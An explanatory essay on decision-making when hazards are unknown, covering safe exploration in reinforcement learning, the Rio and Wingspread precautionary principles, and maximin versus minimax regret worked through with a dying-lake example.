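# Precaution and safe exploration when the hazards are unknown

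## Kinds of not knowing and the problem of exploring safely

Safe exploration means learning by trial without causing unacceptable harm. Someone who gathers wild mushrooms with no guidebook and nobody to ask can find out which kinds are poisonous only by eating them. Most mistakes will give her a stomach ache, and she will recover and know better, but a few would kill her. Eating none of them would be safe, but she would miss a good food and learn nothing about which kinds are poisonous.

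A company with a new chemical is in much the same position, and so is a robot in a building it has never entered. Several fields have proposed rules for such situations. Environmental law has precautionary principles, some of which allow, and others require, protective measures before anyone has proved harm. Decision theory has maximin (choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad) and minimax regret (choose the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest). Machine learning researchers design algorithms that explore while keeping harm within limits. Which of these approaches is useful depends a good deal on what the decision maker does not know.

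### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

A hazard is a possible source of harm, whether or not anyone has thought of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes three conditions in which a person may face a hazard. Under risk, she knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under uncertainty, she knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Under ignorance, she does not know all the possible outcomes.

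The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 study of how regulators dealt with past hazards, gives dated examples of risk, uncertainty and ignorance. Asbestos since 1965 is an example of risk, because the diseases and their probabilities are known. Antibiotics in animal feed since 1969 are an example of uncertainty, because regulators knew that the practice might make human infections resistant but not how likely that was. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are an example of ignorance before 1974, when scientists proposed how they could destroy the ozone layer. Until then, nobody had identified an ozone hole as a possible harm. According to *Twelve late lessons*, a chapter of the same study, CFCs were fairly inert under normal conditions and less hazardous, by the usual measures, than the substances they replaced. The risk assessments never covered the conditions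 under which CFCs did their damage.

A hazard can change category as people learn. The agency lists asbestos twice because the cancer mesothelioma was a case of ignorance until 1959. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) says such changes may be a reason to delay regulatory decisions until more information arrives, though he adds that the delay may itself lead to many deaths. He also points out that the categories have no sharp boundaries. Someone who knows only that a probability lies between 10% and 20% faces what he calls bounded uncertainty, which gets closer to risk as the range narrows. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* notes that people very rarely know probabilities with certainty, so pure risk is rare.

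Ignorance is hard to deal with because nobody can investigate a hazard that nobody has thought of. The philosopher Hansson (1994), in *Decision Theory*, gives the example of the physicists who built the first nuclear bomb. They worried that it might set off a reaction through the whole atmosphere, but their calculations convinced them that they could neglect this possibility. They could not have done the same for a catastrophic effect they had not thought of. But any action might have such an effect, since even a rise in government pensions might lead to a nuclear war through some unforeseeable chain of events.

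Hansson answers with a checklist that gives unknown possibilities weight when one option carries more of them than its alternatives, when the proposal is new, when nothing limits its effects in space or time, and when it disturbs a complex system that may not return to balance. These tests give reason to worry about a genetically altered earthworm but not about a pension rise. But they can mislead. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned against producing polywater, a supposed polymer form of water, in case it replaced all the natural water on earth. Polywater would have raised concern on all four counts, but scientists soon showed that it did not exist. Hansson remarks that we might still not know this if they had heeded the warning.

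Older texts can use these terms differently. Hansson uses "uncertainty" for partial knowledge of the probabilities, "ignorance" for no knowledge of them, and "unknown possibilities" for incomplete lists of outcomes. A rule "for decisions under ignorance" in such a text usually assumes a complete list of outcomes, which makes it a rule for uncertainty in the sense given above.

### What a decision table requires

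Decision theorists usually set out a choice as a table. The rows are the options, the columns are states of the world that the decision maker does not control, and each cell holds a payoff, or utility. Hansson's example is whether to take an umbrella.

| | It rains | It does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 15 | 15 |
| No umbrella | 0 | 18 |

The standard rule under risk is to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying each payoff by the probability of its state, adding up each row, and choosing the row with the highest total. With a 10% chance of rain, taking the umbrella is worth 15 and leaving it is worth 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, so leaving it is better. With a 50% chance, leaving it is worth only 9. Taking the umbrella is better whenever the chance of rain is above one in six.

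The rule therefore requires a full list of options, a full list of states, a payoff for every option in every state, and a probability for every state. The mushroom gatherer knows her options, to eat or not to eat, but little else. She has no probabilities, and there may be states she has never thought of, such as the mushroom being harmless unless she drinks wine with it.

One old remedy for missing probabilities is the principle of insufficient reason, which gives every state the same probability if there is no reason to think one likelier than another. If the states are "rain" and "dry", each gets one half. Hansson shows that the result depends on how one divides up the states. If "rain" is split into "light rain" and "heavy rain", the probability of a dry day drops to a third. The division can even change the advice. If dry weather is instead split into six kinds and rain is left whole,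 rain gets one seventh, which is just low enough to justify leaving the umbrella at home, although nothing about the weather has changed. The principle also doesn't help when a column is missing from the table altogether.

Even good probabilities do not settle every decision, because the usual argument for expected utility relies on outcomes averaging out over many cases. Suppose compulsory seat belts would cut expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300. There are enough accidents for luck to even out, so the rule will actually save about a hundred lives a year. Hansson objects that the argument fails for a unique decision, and that no number of other decisions, however well made, can offset a nuclear war. Theories of learning have the same weakness.

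### An agent that explores

Computer scientists study learning by trial and error under the name reinforcement learning, and they usually model it as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action. It then receives a numerical reward and moves to a next state. The chances of each reward and next state depend only on the present state and the action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent may face. If the agent knew all the chances, it could calculate the best policy, but an exploring agent has to learn them by acting.

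The simplest version is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine. It has only one state, and the actions are levers. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, imagine a player who has pulled each of two levers five times. The left one paid $0, $10, $0, $0 and $10, an average of $4. The right one paid $10 and then nothing, an average of $2. She has ten pulls left. She can stay with the left lever, which looks better so far (exploitation), or go back to the right one in case it was only unlucky (exploration). Exploring uses up pulls that might have earned more on the left.

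Experience cannot reduce some kinds of uncertainty. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives an example with two levers. The first lever's chance of giving a reward is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's is between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism picks new chances at every step, so past pulls don't help predict the next one. The paper's agent chooses based on the worst case, so it keeps pulling the second lever, whose chance cannot fall below 0.4, even if the first has been giving rewards more often.

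Ignorance is harder to model, because a standard Markov decision process assumes that the agent has the complete list of states and actions. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, object that people who buy insurance may not be aware of every contingency, and that players of a video game may not know every move. They add an "explore" action, through which the agent can discover actions it did not know it had. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) describes an agent whose list of states grows during learning and who gives each new state an uninformative starting value. The algorithm is guaranteed to perform about as well as methods that never face unknown states. But the agent adds a state to its list by encountering it, so the method gives little protection against deadly states.

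### Optimism and the errors it assumes away

Many algorithms balance exploring and exploiting through optimism, which means acting as if the world were as good as the data still allow. Lattimore and Szepesvári give the example of a visitor to a new country choosing between the local food and a well-known chain restaurant. An optimist tries the local food and loses a meal or two if it is bad, while a pessimist may stay with the chain and never learn whether the local food is better.

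The upper confidence bound algorithm turns this attitude into a score for each action:

average reward so far + √(2 ln(1/δ) ÷ number of tries)

Here δ is roughly the accepted chance that the score is below the action's true average. Take δ = 0.05 and rewards between 0 and 1. An action with an average of 0.6 over 100 tries scores 0.84. One with an average of only 0.4 over 10 tries scores 1.17, so the algorithm picks it. Further tries shrink the added term, so an action with a low true average soon loses its high score. An action with no tries has an infinite score. The algorithm therefore tries every action at least once, so a gatherer who followed it would eat some of every kind of mushroom in the wood.

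Theorists judge such algorithms by their regret, which has two meanings. In a decision table, regret is the gap between what an option yields in a state and the best that any option would have yielded there. Leaving the umbrella at home has a regret of 15 if it rains, and carrying it has a regret of 3 if the day is dry. In learning theory, the word usually means cumulative regret, a learner's total shortfall over time against a reference policy. If the left lever pays $4 on average and the right pays $2, a learner that pulls the right one twice before settling on the left has an expected cumulative regret of $4 against a policy of always pulling the left.

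| Step | Lever pulled | Average reward of that lever | Average reward of the best lever | Cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | Right | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | Left | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If she stays with the left lever, her total regret remains at 4. The average per step is 1.33 after three steps and 0.04 after a hundred. Regret is sublinear when this average goes to zero, which is the usual mark of successful learning. If the first pull of the right lever instead jams the machine so that it never pays again, her total regret is 4, 8 and 12 after the first three steps and 400 after a hundred, so the average stays at 4 however much she has learned.

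The jammed machine is a trap, a state with poor reward that the agent cannot escape. Entering a trap is one kind of catastrophe, an error that no later success can make up for. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash however well it drives afterwards. They observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that the agent can recover from every error.

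The assumption comes in several forms. For bandits, bounding the rewards is enough, because it limits the loss from any single pull (Liaw and Plaut, 2025, *Learning When Not to Learn*). For Markov decision processes, theorists often return the agent to a starting state after each episode, as in the 2025 model with the growing list of states. Others require that the agent can get from any state to any other. Such a world contains no real danger, according to Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. A less obvious form compares the agent only with the best possible performance from its current position. Cohen and colleagues concede that, by this standard, an agent in a trap is acting optimally, because it can do nothing better.

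Under any of these assumptions, trying everything is harmless in the long run, much as the seat-belt argument is sound when there are many accidents. If none of them holds, the learner has to find out which actions are catastrophic without trying them. Proofs about worlds with traps show how much then depends on her other sources of information. Liaw and Plaut recommend pessimism for these settings, which means preferring inaction when the evidence is insufficient. This requires a fallback action known in advance to be safe. The gatherer has one as long as she has bread at home.

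### The agent's choice and the designers' choice

A robot's designers usually fix its rule for choosing actions before it acts. Much of bandit theory, as Lattimore and Szepesvári describe it, is about designing policies for a class of environments, a set of possible worlds that the designer takes to include the real one. The choice of rule has its own decision table, with learning algorithms as rows, the worlds in the class as columns, and each algorithm's cumulative regret in each world in the cells. A designer who wants the algorithm whose largest entry is smallest is applying minimax regret, so both meanings of "regret" apply here. For levers that either give a reward or don't, the best achievable worst case grows in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. A designer who instead weights the worlds by probability and takes an average is using expected utility again.

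An agent can therefore follow its policy perfectly and still do harm that its designers never listed. If the designers considered only worlds with bounded rewards, an algorithm that tries everything once may have an excellent guarantee in those worlds, but the guarantee doesn't hold in a world where pulling one of the levers is lethal.

Designers also have options that the agent lacks. They can train it in a laboratory where every error is recoverable, although Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will still meet unfamiliar situations in use. They can also give it a mentor to ask, or decide not to release it. Precautionary principles are rules for the people who make these decisions and for their regulators, while a safe-exploration objective governs what the agent does once it is in use.

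## The Rio Declaration and the Wingspread Statement

Two short texts from the 1990s are the usual examples of weak and strong precaution. In June 1992, governments agreed on the 27 principles of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under Principle 15, states are to apply a "precautionary approach" as far as their capabilities allow. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", they may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

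Thirty-two scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists produced the Wingspread Statement at a meeting in Wisconsin in January 1998. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American organisation that links science with the public interest, convened the meeting with several partners. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) records the participants' complaint that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt. When harm follows, the victims have the difficult task of proving its cause. The participants therefore went further than Rio on nearly every point.

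| | Rio, Principle 15 | Wingspread |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | States, according to their capabilities | Governments, companies, communities, scientists and other individuals |
| Trigger | A threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment | A threat of harm to human health or the environment |
| Standard of evidence | Less than full scientific certainty | Some causal links may still lack full scientific proof |
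| Measure | No delay to cost-effective measures on grounds of uncertainty | Take precautionary measures |
| Burden of proof | No rule | On whoever proposes the activity |
| Procedure | No rule | Open, informed and democratic, with a look at all alternatives, including no action |

Suppose a company wants to sell a new solvent, and a few laboratory studies suggest that it could wipe out the fish in any river it reaches. Under Rio, a minister cannot use the lack of proof as a reason not to restrict the solvent, but she can still decline because a restriction would cost too much. Under Wingspread, she should take some measure, though the statement does not specify whether that means a warning label or a ban. The company also has to show that the solvent is safe. If the studies pointed only to a mild skin rash, Wingspread would still apply but Rio would not.

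This is why most writers call Rio weak and Wingspread strong. Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002) dislike these labels because they think the difference is one of kind, not degree. In *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, they call Rio "argumentative" because it restricts the reasons people may give for waiting, and Wingspread "prescriptive" because it requires action.

### Who has to prove what

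Under the Wingspread Statement, proponents must show that a product is safe up to some threshold, which the statement does not specify. Previously, opponents had to show harm up to some threshold. Some critics think a company must now prove with certainty that its product is harmless, which nobody can do, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a misconception. In *The Precautionary Principle*, a fact sheet for the conference, Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues (1998) point to drug approval, where a manufacturer must demonstrate that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. They would also allow a technology if its proponents showed that it was "safe or necessary" and had no better alternative. This is much looser than the statement, because a dangerous product could pass if people needed it enough.

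One argument for shifting the burden of proof is that if a chemical counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker may be better off not testing it. Tickner cites a report by the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, which found that 71% of about 3,000 widely produced chemicals lacked even minimal screening data. This finding is consistent with the argument but doesn't show why the tests were missing. The legal scholar Arcuri proposes sharing the burden, so that opponents must offer some evidence of serious or irreversible harm and proponents must supply information to get approval.

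A burden on companies can also be fairly light. A 1989 Massachusetts law required firms using large amounts of some 900 chemicals to study ways of using less, but did not require them to adopt any. Tickner reports that between 1990 and 1995 the firms cut their toxic emissions by more than two thirds and their use of the chemicals by 20%, and that the law saved industry about $15 million. He gives no comparison with states without such a law, so some of the reduction may have had other causes.

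### The form that all versions share

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Steel describes every application of the principle as a "tripod" of a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. The precaution is recommended if the threat is bad enough and the evidence is good enough. One version might ban any activity that could possibly cause irreversible harm, while another might apply only when there is some scientific evidence of irreversible harm, and require a substitute only if a feasible one exists. Sandin and colleagues add a fourth element, whether the precaution is mandatory or merely permitted.

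The economist Randall, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, frames precaution in terms of evidence (E), threat (T) and remedy (R). If there is evidence stronger than E that an activity poses a threat more serious than T, the remedy should be more potent than R. He defines a threat as a chance of harm, so the size and likelihood of the harm both count. A remedy should protect people and also produce new evidence about the threat. A temporary limit on fishing, for instance, protects the stock and lets biologists see whether it recovers. Randall requires less evidence and a less serious threat to justify a remedy when it is likely to produce more new evidence.

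Randall's full version of the precautionary principle is narrower than the Wingspread Statement's. It requires credible scientific evidence of a plausible threat of disproportionate harm, and it calls for measures beyond those of ordinary risk management, in which experts estimate outcomes and likelihoods and officials then compare costs with benefits. Randall treats it as a moral principle that officials must weigh against others.

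Precautionary principles also differ in what they govern. Some select an action, some set a procedure, such as who bears the burden of proof, and others set standards of evidence. Toxicologists, for example, usually set the limit for people at one hundredth of the dose that proved acceptable in animals. They do this without believing that people are a hundred times more sensitive. The margin reflects a preference for false alarms over missed hazards, which makes sense for a regulator even if a scientist looking for the truth would usually prefer the reverse.

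### Trivial or paralysing

Critics often object that weak versions of the precautionary principle are trivial and strong ones incoherent, which Steel calls the dilemma objection. Sunstein holds that weak versions have no force because everyone already complies with them, and the philosopher McKinnon notes that a government could comply without ever taking a precaution. Even Sandin and colleagues, who defend precaution, think the Rio Declaration does little more than rule out arguments from ignorance, which most people already regard as fallacies.

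But people do make such arguments. In several of the European Environment Agency's historical cases, opponents of regulation relied on the lack of conclusive proof. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk. Steel also argues that the weak principle conflicts with relying on cost-benefit analysis alone. If officials may act only after showing that the expected benefits exceed the expected costs, they cannot act when they have no probabilities. These replies answer Sunstein better than they answer McKinnon, because the weak principle still requires no particular measure.

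Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, makes the opposite complaint about strong versions of the principle, which he calls "literally paralyzing". Regulation and inaction both create risks, so a rule against every unproven threat forbids strict regulation, inaction and everything in between.

Sandin and colleagues discuss the related charge that the principle is absolutist. They imagine a food colouring, R&D Orange No. 17, with a one in ten million trillion chance of causing cancer over a 70-year life. Cancer is serious and food tastes nearly as good without the colouring, so the principle seems to require a ban. The philosophers McKinney and Manson extended this reasoning to argue that any action, or the failure to take it, might have an unforeseen catastrophic effect, so the principle would prohibit both.

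Sandin and colleagues reply that precaution requires some evidence of a possible hazard. Regulators can also ignore any probability below a fixed limit, known as a *de minimis* level. They need to know only that the probability is below the limit, not its exact value. This deals with the colouring but, as Steel points out, not with Sunstein's objection, because the probability of harm from a precaution may also be above the limit.

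Randall objects that Sunstein attacks a version of the precautionary principle that hardly anyone holds. Most versions apply only to severe threats, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. This objection works better as a defense of Rio than of Wingspread, because Wingspread's wording covers any threat of harm to health or the environment.

Another defence, which Steel attributes to Sandin, is that a precaution guards against one particular danger. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics is taking a precaution against infection, so the danger of breeding resistant bacteria does not count against it. Steel sees no good reason to exclude a plausible and serious harm. Others argue that the duty not to cause harm is weightier than the duty to do good. Steel answers that regulating is itself an action, so a government whose regulation hurts people has breached the weightier duty,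 while the case for regulating rests on the lighter duty to protect the public.

Sandin and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to narrow framing. A ministry that considers pesticides without considering nutrition may choose badly whatever rule it uses, even if it maximises expected utility. Sandin and colleagues recommend applying the precautionary principle to the precautions themselves, which is sensible but leaves open what to do when a precaution fails.

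### Vagueness, values and science

*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) finds ambiguities in all the formulations it examines, and no core that they share. Critics still find current versions of the principle too vague to guide decisions, according to *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023).

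Sandin and colleagues partly concede that the principle is vague. They note that other rules are vague too, but that courts and agencies have spent longer interpreting them. They propose specifying the hazards the principle covers, the evidence it requires, the measures it refers to and how binding they are. Rio and Wingspread both allow action on less than full proof, but their main gap is that neither sets a minimum standard of evidence. A Swedish chemicals law of 1985 did set one, requiring a "reasonable scientific foundation". Some authors have tried to make the principle precise through decision theory instead, but they disagree on whether precaution means maximin or minimax regret, which can lead to opposite choices.

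Sandin and colleagues answer the charge that precaution is a value judgement by arguing that waiting for full proof is one too. They also deny that the principle is unscientific, because it does not contradict science and no decision rule comes from science alone. Two regulators can interpret the same studies in the same way and still disagree about how much evidence justifies a ban.

This works for rules about action, but less well when values also enter the research, as Steel thinks they legitimately may. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, a critical review of his book, gives the example of genetically modified crops. Scientists using precautionary methods are more likely to report a possible harm. Regulators in a government committed to precaution then judge that report by a precautionary rule, so the same harm may count two or three times.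 Steel's condition that values must never override the pursuit of truth limits this double counting but does not remove it.

Peterson, a co-author of the 2002 defence, later argued that every serious version of the principle conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice.

### Steel's repair

Steel accepts that a precautionary principle is useless if it forbids the precautions it requires, and he designs his version to avoid this. He starts with a "meta-precautionary principle", under which officials must not treat uncertainty as grounds for doing nothing about a serious environmental threat. This rules out any method of choosing that would leave an official unable to act until the science is certain, but it doesn't determine which precaution to choose, such as whether to limit arsenic in drinking water to 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion.

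Boyer (2019), in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015*, quotes a definite rule derived from the tripod, which Steel favours: if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which an activity can lead to a catastrophe, regulators should phase out or significantly restrict that activity.

Finally, the precaution must be proportional to the threat, which for Steel requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution must not also be grounds for rejecting it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass this test. To find a suitable version, officials set a safety target and count any failure to meet it as the harm. They then choose the least demanding standard of evidence that still satisfies the consistency requirement.

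Steel applies this to climate change. He counts the severe harm that warming could do to many millions of people as a catastrophe, but not the cost of an effective carbon tax, estimated at 1% to 3.5% of world economic output by 2050. So his rule supports the tax without also condemning it. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that he never explains what makes a loss of health or income catastrophic, or how to compare the two.

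### A pesticide and a famine

Sandin and colleagues briefly mention a harder case, a pesticide in a developing country where a ban could lead to crop failure and famine. Suppose the pesticide could damage the brains of millions of children by a plausible mechanism, though nobody has shown that it does. Wingspread calls for measures against the pesticide, but a ban raises a threat of harm too. Steel's rule also requires regulators to phase out or restrict the pesticide, and they can then check each way of doing so.

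| Precaution | Plausible route to catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ban | Crop failure and famine | Inconsistent |
| Switch to a less neurotoxic pesticide that may cause cancer | Mass cancer deaths, if the mechanism is plausible and the numbers large enough | Depends on the evidence |
| Slow phase-out, with grain reserves | None known | Consistent |
| Use only on staple crops | None known | Consistent |

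If the last two options both meet the safety target, the cheaper one is the efficient choice. So the rule avoids paralysis here, mainly because there are options between a ban and unrestricted use.

Suppose that only an immediate ban would protect the children. If the evidence of brain damage is strong and famine is merely plausible, regulators can raise the standard from a plausible mechanism to strong evidence. Only the pesticide then meets the standard, so the ban becomes consistent. But if the evidence is equally strong on both sides and the harms are equally grave, no change to the standard will separate them. Steel's principle then cannot justify a ban, and the regulators need another way to choose between the two dangers.

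The choice of version also matters. A version that forbids anything with a possible harm would rule out all the options in the table. Steel thinks consistency eliminates such versions, but Munthe (2015), in *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*, argues that it only prevents them from justifying any precaution. Munthe also points out that many versions can meet both requirements while demanding very different sacrifices. Steel's procedure narrows the choice once there is a safety target, but setting the target is an ethical decision, and Munthe thinks Steel needs an ethical theory to make it.

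Steel instead uses history to support precaution. He finds many harmful delays in addressing environmental dangers and few harmful overreactions. One supposed overreaction was a warning label on American products containing saccharin. Munthe replies that this record does not show that applying the principle would have led to better results. Boyer adds that the record supports precaution only in health and environmental policy, and only against catastrophes with a plausible mechanism, although Steel also applies the principle to preemptive war and to riding a motorcycle without a helmet.

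The consistency test has another limit when hazards are unknown, because regulators can check a precaution only against harms someone has thought of. Before anyone suspected that CFCs threatened the ozone layer, a regulator could have recommended them as a safer substitute without failing Steel's test.

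## A dying lake and two rules for the worst case

When a precaution may itself do harm, regulators need a way to choose between the dangers. Maximin and minimax regret let them do so without probabilities, but they can lead to opposite choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example from Hansson's *The Limits of Precaution* (1997) about a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands.

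Suppose a ministry can add large amounts of iron acetate to the water or do nothing. Some scientists think the iron will save the lake, which will die without it. Others think the lake will recover whatever the ministry does, and a third group thinks it will die whatever the ministry does. They all agree that the iron would harm land animals that drink the water, though this would be less serious than losing the lake. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the payoffs are:

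| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

(The encyclopedia prints the first payoff as 5, but its regret table requires −5.)

Under maximin, the ministry does nothing, because the worst outcome is adding iron to a lake that dies anyway. Under minimax regret, the ministry first subtracts each payoff from the best payoff in the same column.

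| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Adding iron has the smaller maximum regret, so under this rule the ministry adds it. The rules disagree because they treat a doomed lake differently. Maximin counts the full −17 against adding iron, while minimax regret counts only 5, because the ministry would lose the other 12 whatever it did.

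### What the rules require

Manski (2026) defines both rules formally in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*. Let w(c, s) be the welfare that option c yields in state s.

- Maximin: choose the c with the largest value of min over s of w(c, s).
- Minimax regret: choose the c with the smallest value of max over s of [max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s)], where d runs through all the available options.

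The statistician Abraham Wald published maximin in 1950. According to *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, he adapted it from John von Neumann's game theory by treating Nature as an opponent who always makes the most damaging move. Authors who count losses instead of gains call the same rule minimax. Leonard Savage, another statistician, published minimax regret in 1951.

The ministry only has to rank the outcomes from best to worst to use maximin, but to use minimax regret it also has to measure how far apart they are. Suppose the harm to the animals counts as −7 instead of −5. The ranking doesn't change, so maximin still selects doing nothing. But the largest regret is now 7 for adding iron and 5 for doing nothing, so minimax regret selects doing nothing too. A ministry that can't tell whether the harm is closer to 5 or to 7 can therefore apply maximin but not minimax regret.

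Both rules also require a complete list of states, and Manski acknowledges that decision theory does not try to deal with "unknown unknowns".

### Which rule is precautionary

Hansson thinks maximin is the precautionary rule. To him, taking precautions means avoiding bad outcomes, above all the worst ones, and adding iron could lead to a worse outcome than doing nothing.

In 1993, the economists Chisholm and Clarke preferred minimax regret because it gives some weight to benefits that a decision maker passes up. It can also justify a precaution that might not work, if the damage without it could be large enough. They recommended "dual purpose" policies, such as climate measures that also improve the local environment.

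*Climate policy decisions under uncertainty* (Clarke, 2015) analyses a climate problem with the same structure as the lake problem. A remedy costs C, and the damage it is meant to prevent costs L. The remedy may work, prove unnecessary or fail. The largest regret from using it is C, the wasted cost. The largest regret from not using it is L − C, the damage it would have prevented minus its cost. Minimax regret therefore selects the remedy if L is more than 2C. For the lake, L is 12 and 2C is 10, so the ministry adds the iron.

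Under maximin, a government never uses a remedy that might fail, however small its downside, because a failed remedy adds that downside to the original damage. If the iron did almost no harm to the animals, say −0.01, the worst payoff would be −12.01 with the iron and −12 without it, so the ministry would still do nothing. Clarke calls this an extreme view. It is hard to see why a cautious person would turn down a chance to save the lake with so little harm to the animals.

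But the dispute is partly about what "precaution" means. In *Classical decision rules and adaptation to climate change*, Clarke (2008) describes minimax as a "mathematisation" of the precautionary principle, but argues that minimax regret is the more sensible guide to policy. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2025) counts both rules as forms of precaution. Minimax regret is the more precautionary rule for the lake if precaution means taking measures against a threat, as in the Wingspread Statement, but maximin is more precautionary if it means avoiding the worst outcome.

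### What each rule ignores

The encyclopedia shows maximin's main weakness with a simple table.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Alternative 2 | 15 | 5 |

Maximin selects the first alternative because its worst payoff is 6 instead of 5. The decision maker gives up eight units in Scenario 1 to gain one in Scenario 2. If she later learned that Scenario 1 had a probability of 99%, the expected payoffs would be 6.99 for the first alternative and 14.9 for the second, and keeping to maximin would be absurd. Minimax regret selects the second alternative because its largest regret is 1, compared with 8 for the first.

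Maximin would make more sense here if 5 were below some critical threshold, such as the amount of food a family needs to survive the winter. Defenders of maximin therefore apply it only to certain kinds of decisions.

Minimax regret can also ignore large benefits. Clarke's 2008 paper compares a remedy that is useful only against a disaster with a slightly more expensive one that also brings benefits if there is no disaster. Suppose the ministry could use a second treatment that works whenever iron does and costs 5.5 instead of 5, but brings a benefit of 4 if the lake would have recovered anyway. The largest regrets are 5 for iron, 5.5 for the second treatment and 7 for doing nothing. Minimax regret therefore selects iron, which is half a unit better than the second treatment if the lake is doomed but 3.5 units worse if it recovers. The extra benefit has no effect on the choice because it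 doesn't arise in the state where the second treatment has its largest regret. Clarke finds this counterintuitive, and notes that someone who knew the probabilities could weigh the benefit against the extra cost.

### Bonuses and extra options

We can also judge a rule by whether its advice changes for reasons that seem irrelevant. In *Games Against Nature*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, the mathematician Milnor (1951) used axioms, meaning conditions that a reasonable rule should meet, to study rules for choosing without probabilities.

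Maximin violates one of his axioms, column linearity, which requires that adding the same amount to every payoff in a column should not change the choice. Suppose a donor promises the ministry compensation worth 10 if the lake turns out to have been beyond saving. The payoffs in that column rise to −7 for adding iron and −2 for doing nothing. The worst payoff is now −7 for adding iron and −12 for doing nothing, so maximin switches to adding iron. But the ministry would get the compensation whichever option it chose, so it's odd for the promise to change its decision. The regrets stay the same, because the best payoff in the column also rises by 10.

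Minimax regret violates row adjunction, the axiom that adding a new option should not change the order of the old ones. For example, a drastic treatment might save part of a doomed lake but do great damage otherwise. Its payoff is −20 if iron would have saved the lake or if the lake would have recovered anyway, and −8 if the lake would have died anyway. Adding this option raises the best payoff for a doomed lake from −12 to −8, so the old options' regrets in that case each rise by 4, which can change their order.

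| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | 0 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Do nothing | 7 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Drastic treatment | 15 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Once someone mentions the drastic treatment, the ministry switches from adding iron to doing nothing, even though it doesn't choose that treatment. An opponent of the iron could exploit this by proposing a treatment that he knows the ministry will reject. Under maximin, the new option doesn't change the choice, because its worst payoff is −20 and the worst payoffs of the other two options stay the same.

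Giving every state the same probability satisfies both axioms but violates column duplication, which requires that splitting a state into two identical ones change nothing. The umbrella example had this problem when dry weather was divided into kinds.

| Axiom | Maximin | Minimax regret | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column linearity | Breaks it | Satisfies it | Satisfies it |
| Row adjunction | Satisfies it | Breaks it | Satisfies it |
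| Column duplication | Satisfies it | Satisfies it | Breaks it |

*Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of TU Delft lecture slides on these axioms, treats row adjunction as the most important of the three for its field and therefore favours equal probabilities.

One of several defenses of minimax regret is in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006), which replaces row adjunction with a weaker axiom that minimax regret satisfies. Under this axiom, a new option may change the order of the old ones only if it is the single best option in some state. The drastic treatment is the single best option for a doomed lake, so the axiom allows the ministry's change of mind. The axiom at least rules out manipulation with options that are never the best in any state, but it doesn't explain why the ministry should care about a benefit it doesn't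 intend to pursue.

Manski judges rules by their consequences instead of by axioms about choice. He values minimax regret because it limits how far a decision made without full knowledge can fall short of the best one. On this view, a new option naturally matters because it can change what the best decision would have achieved.

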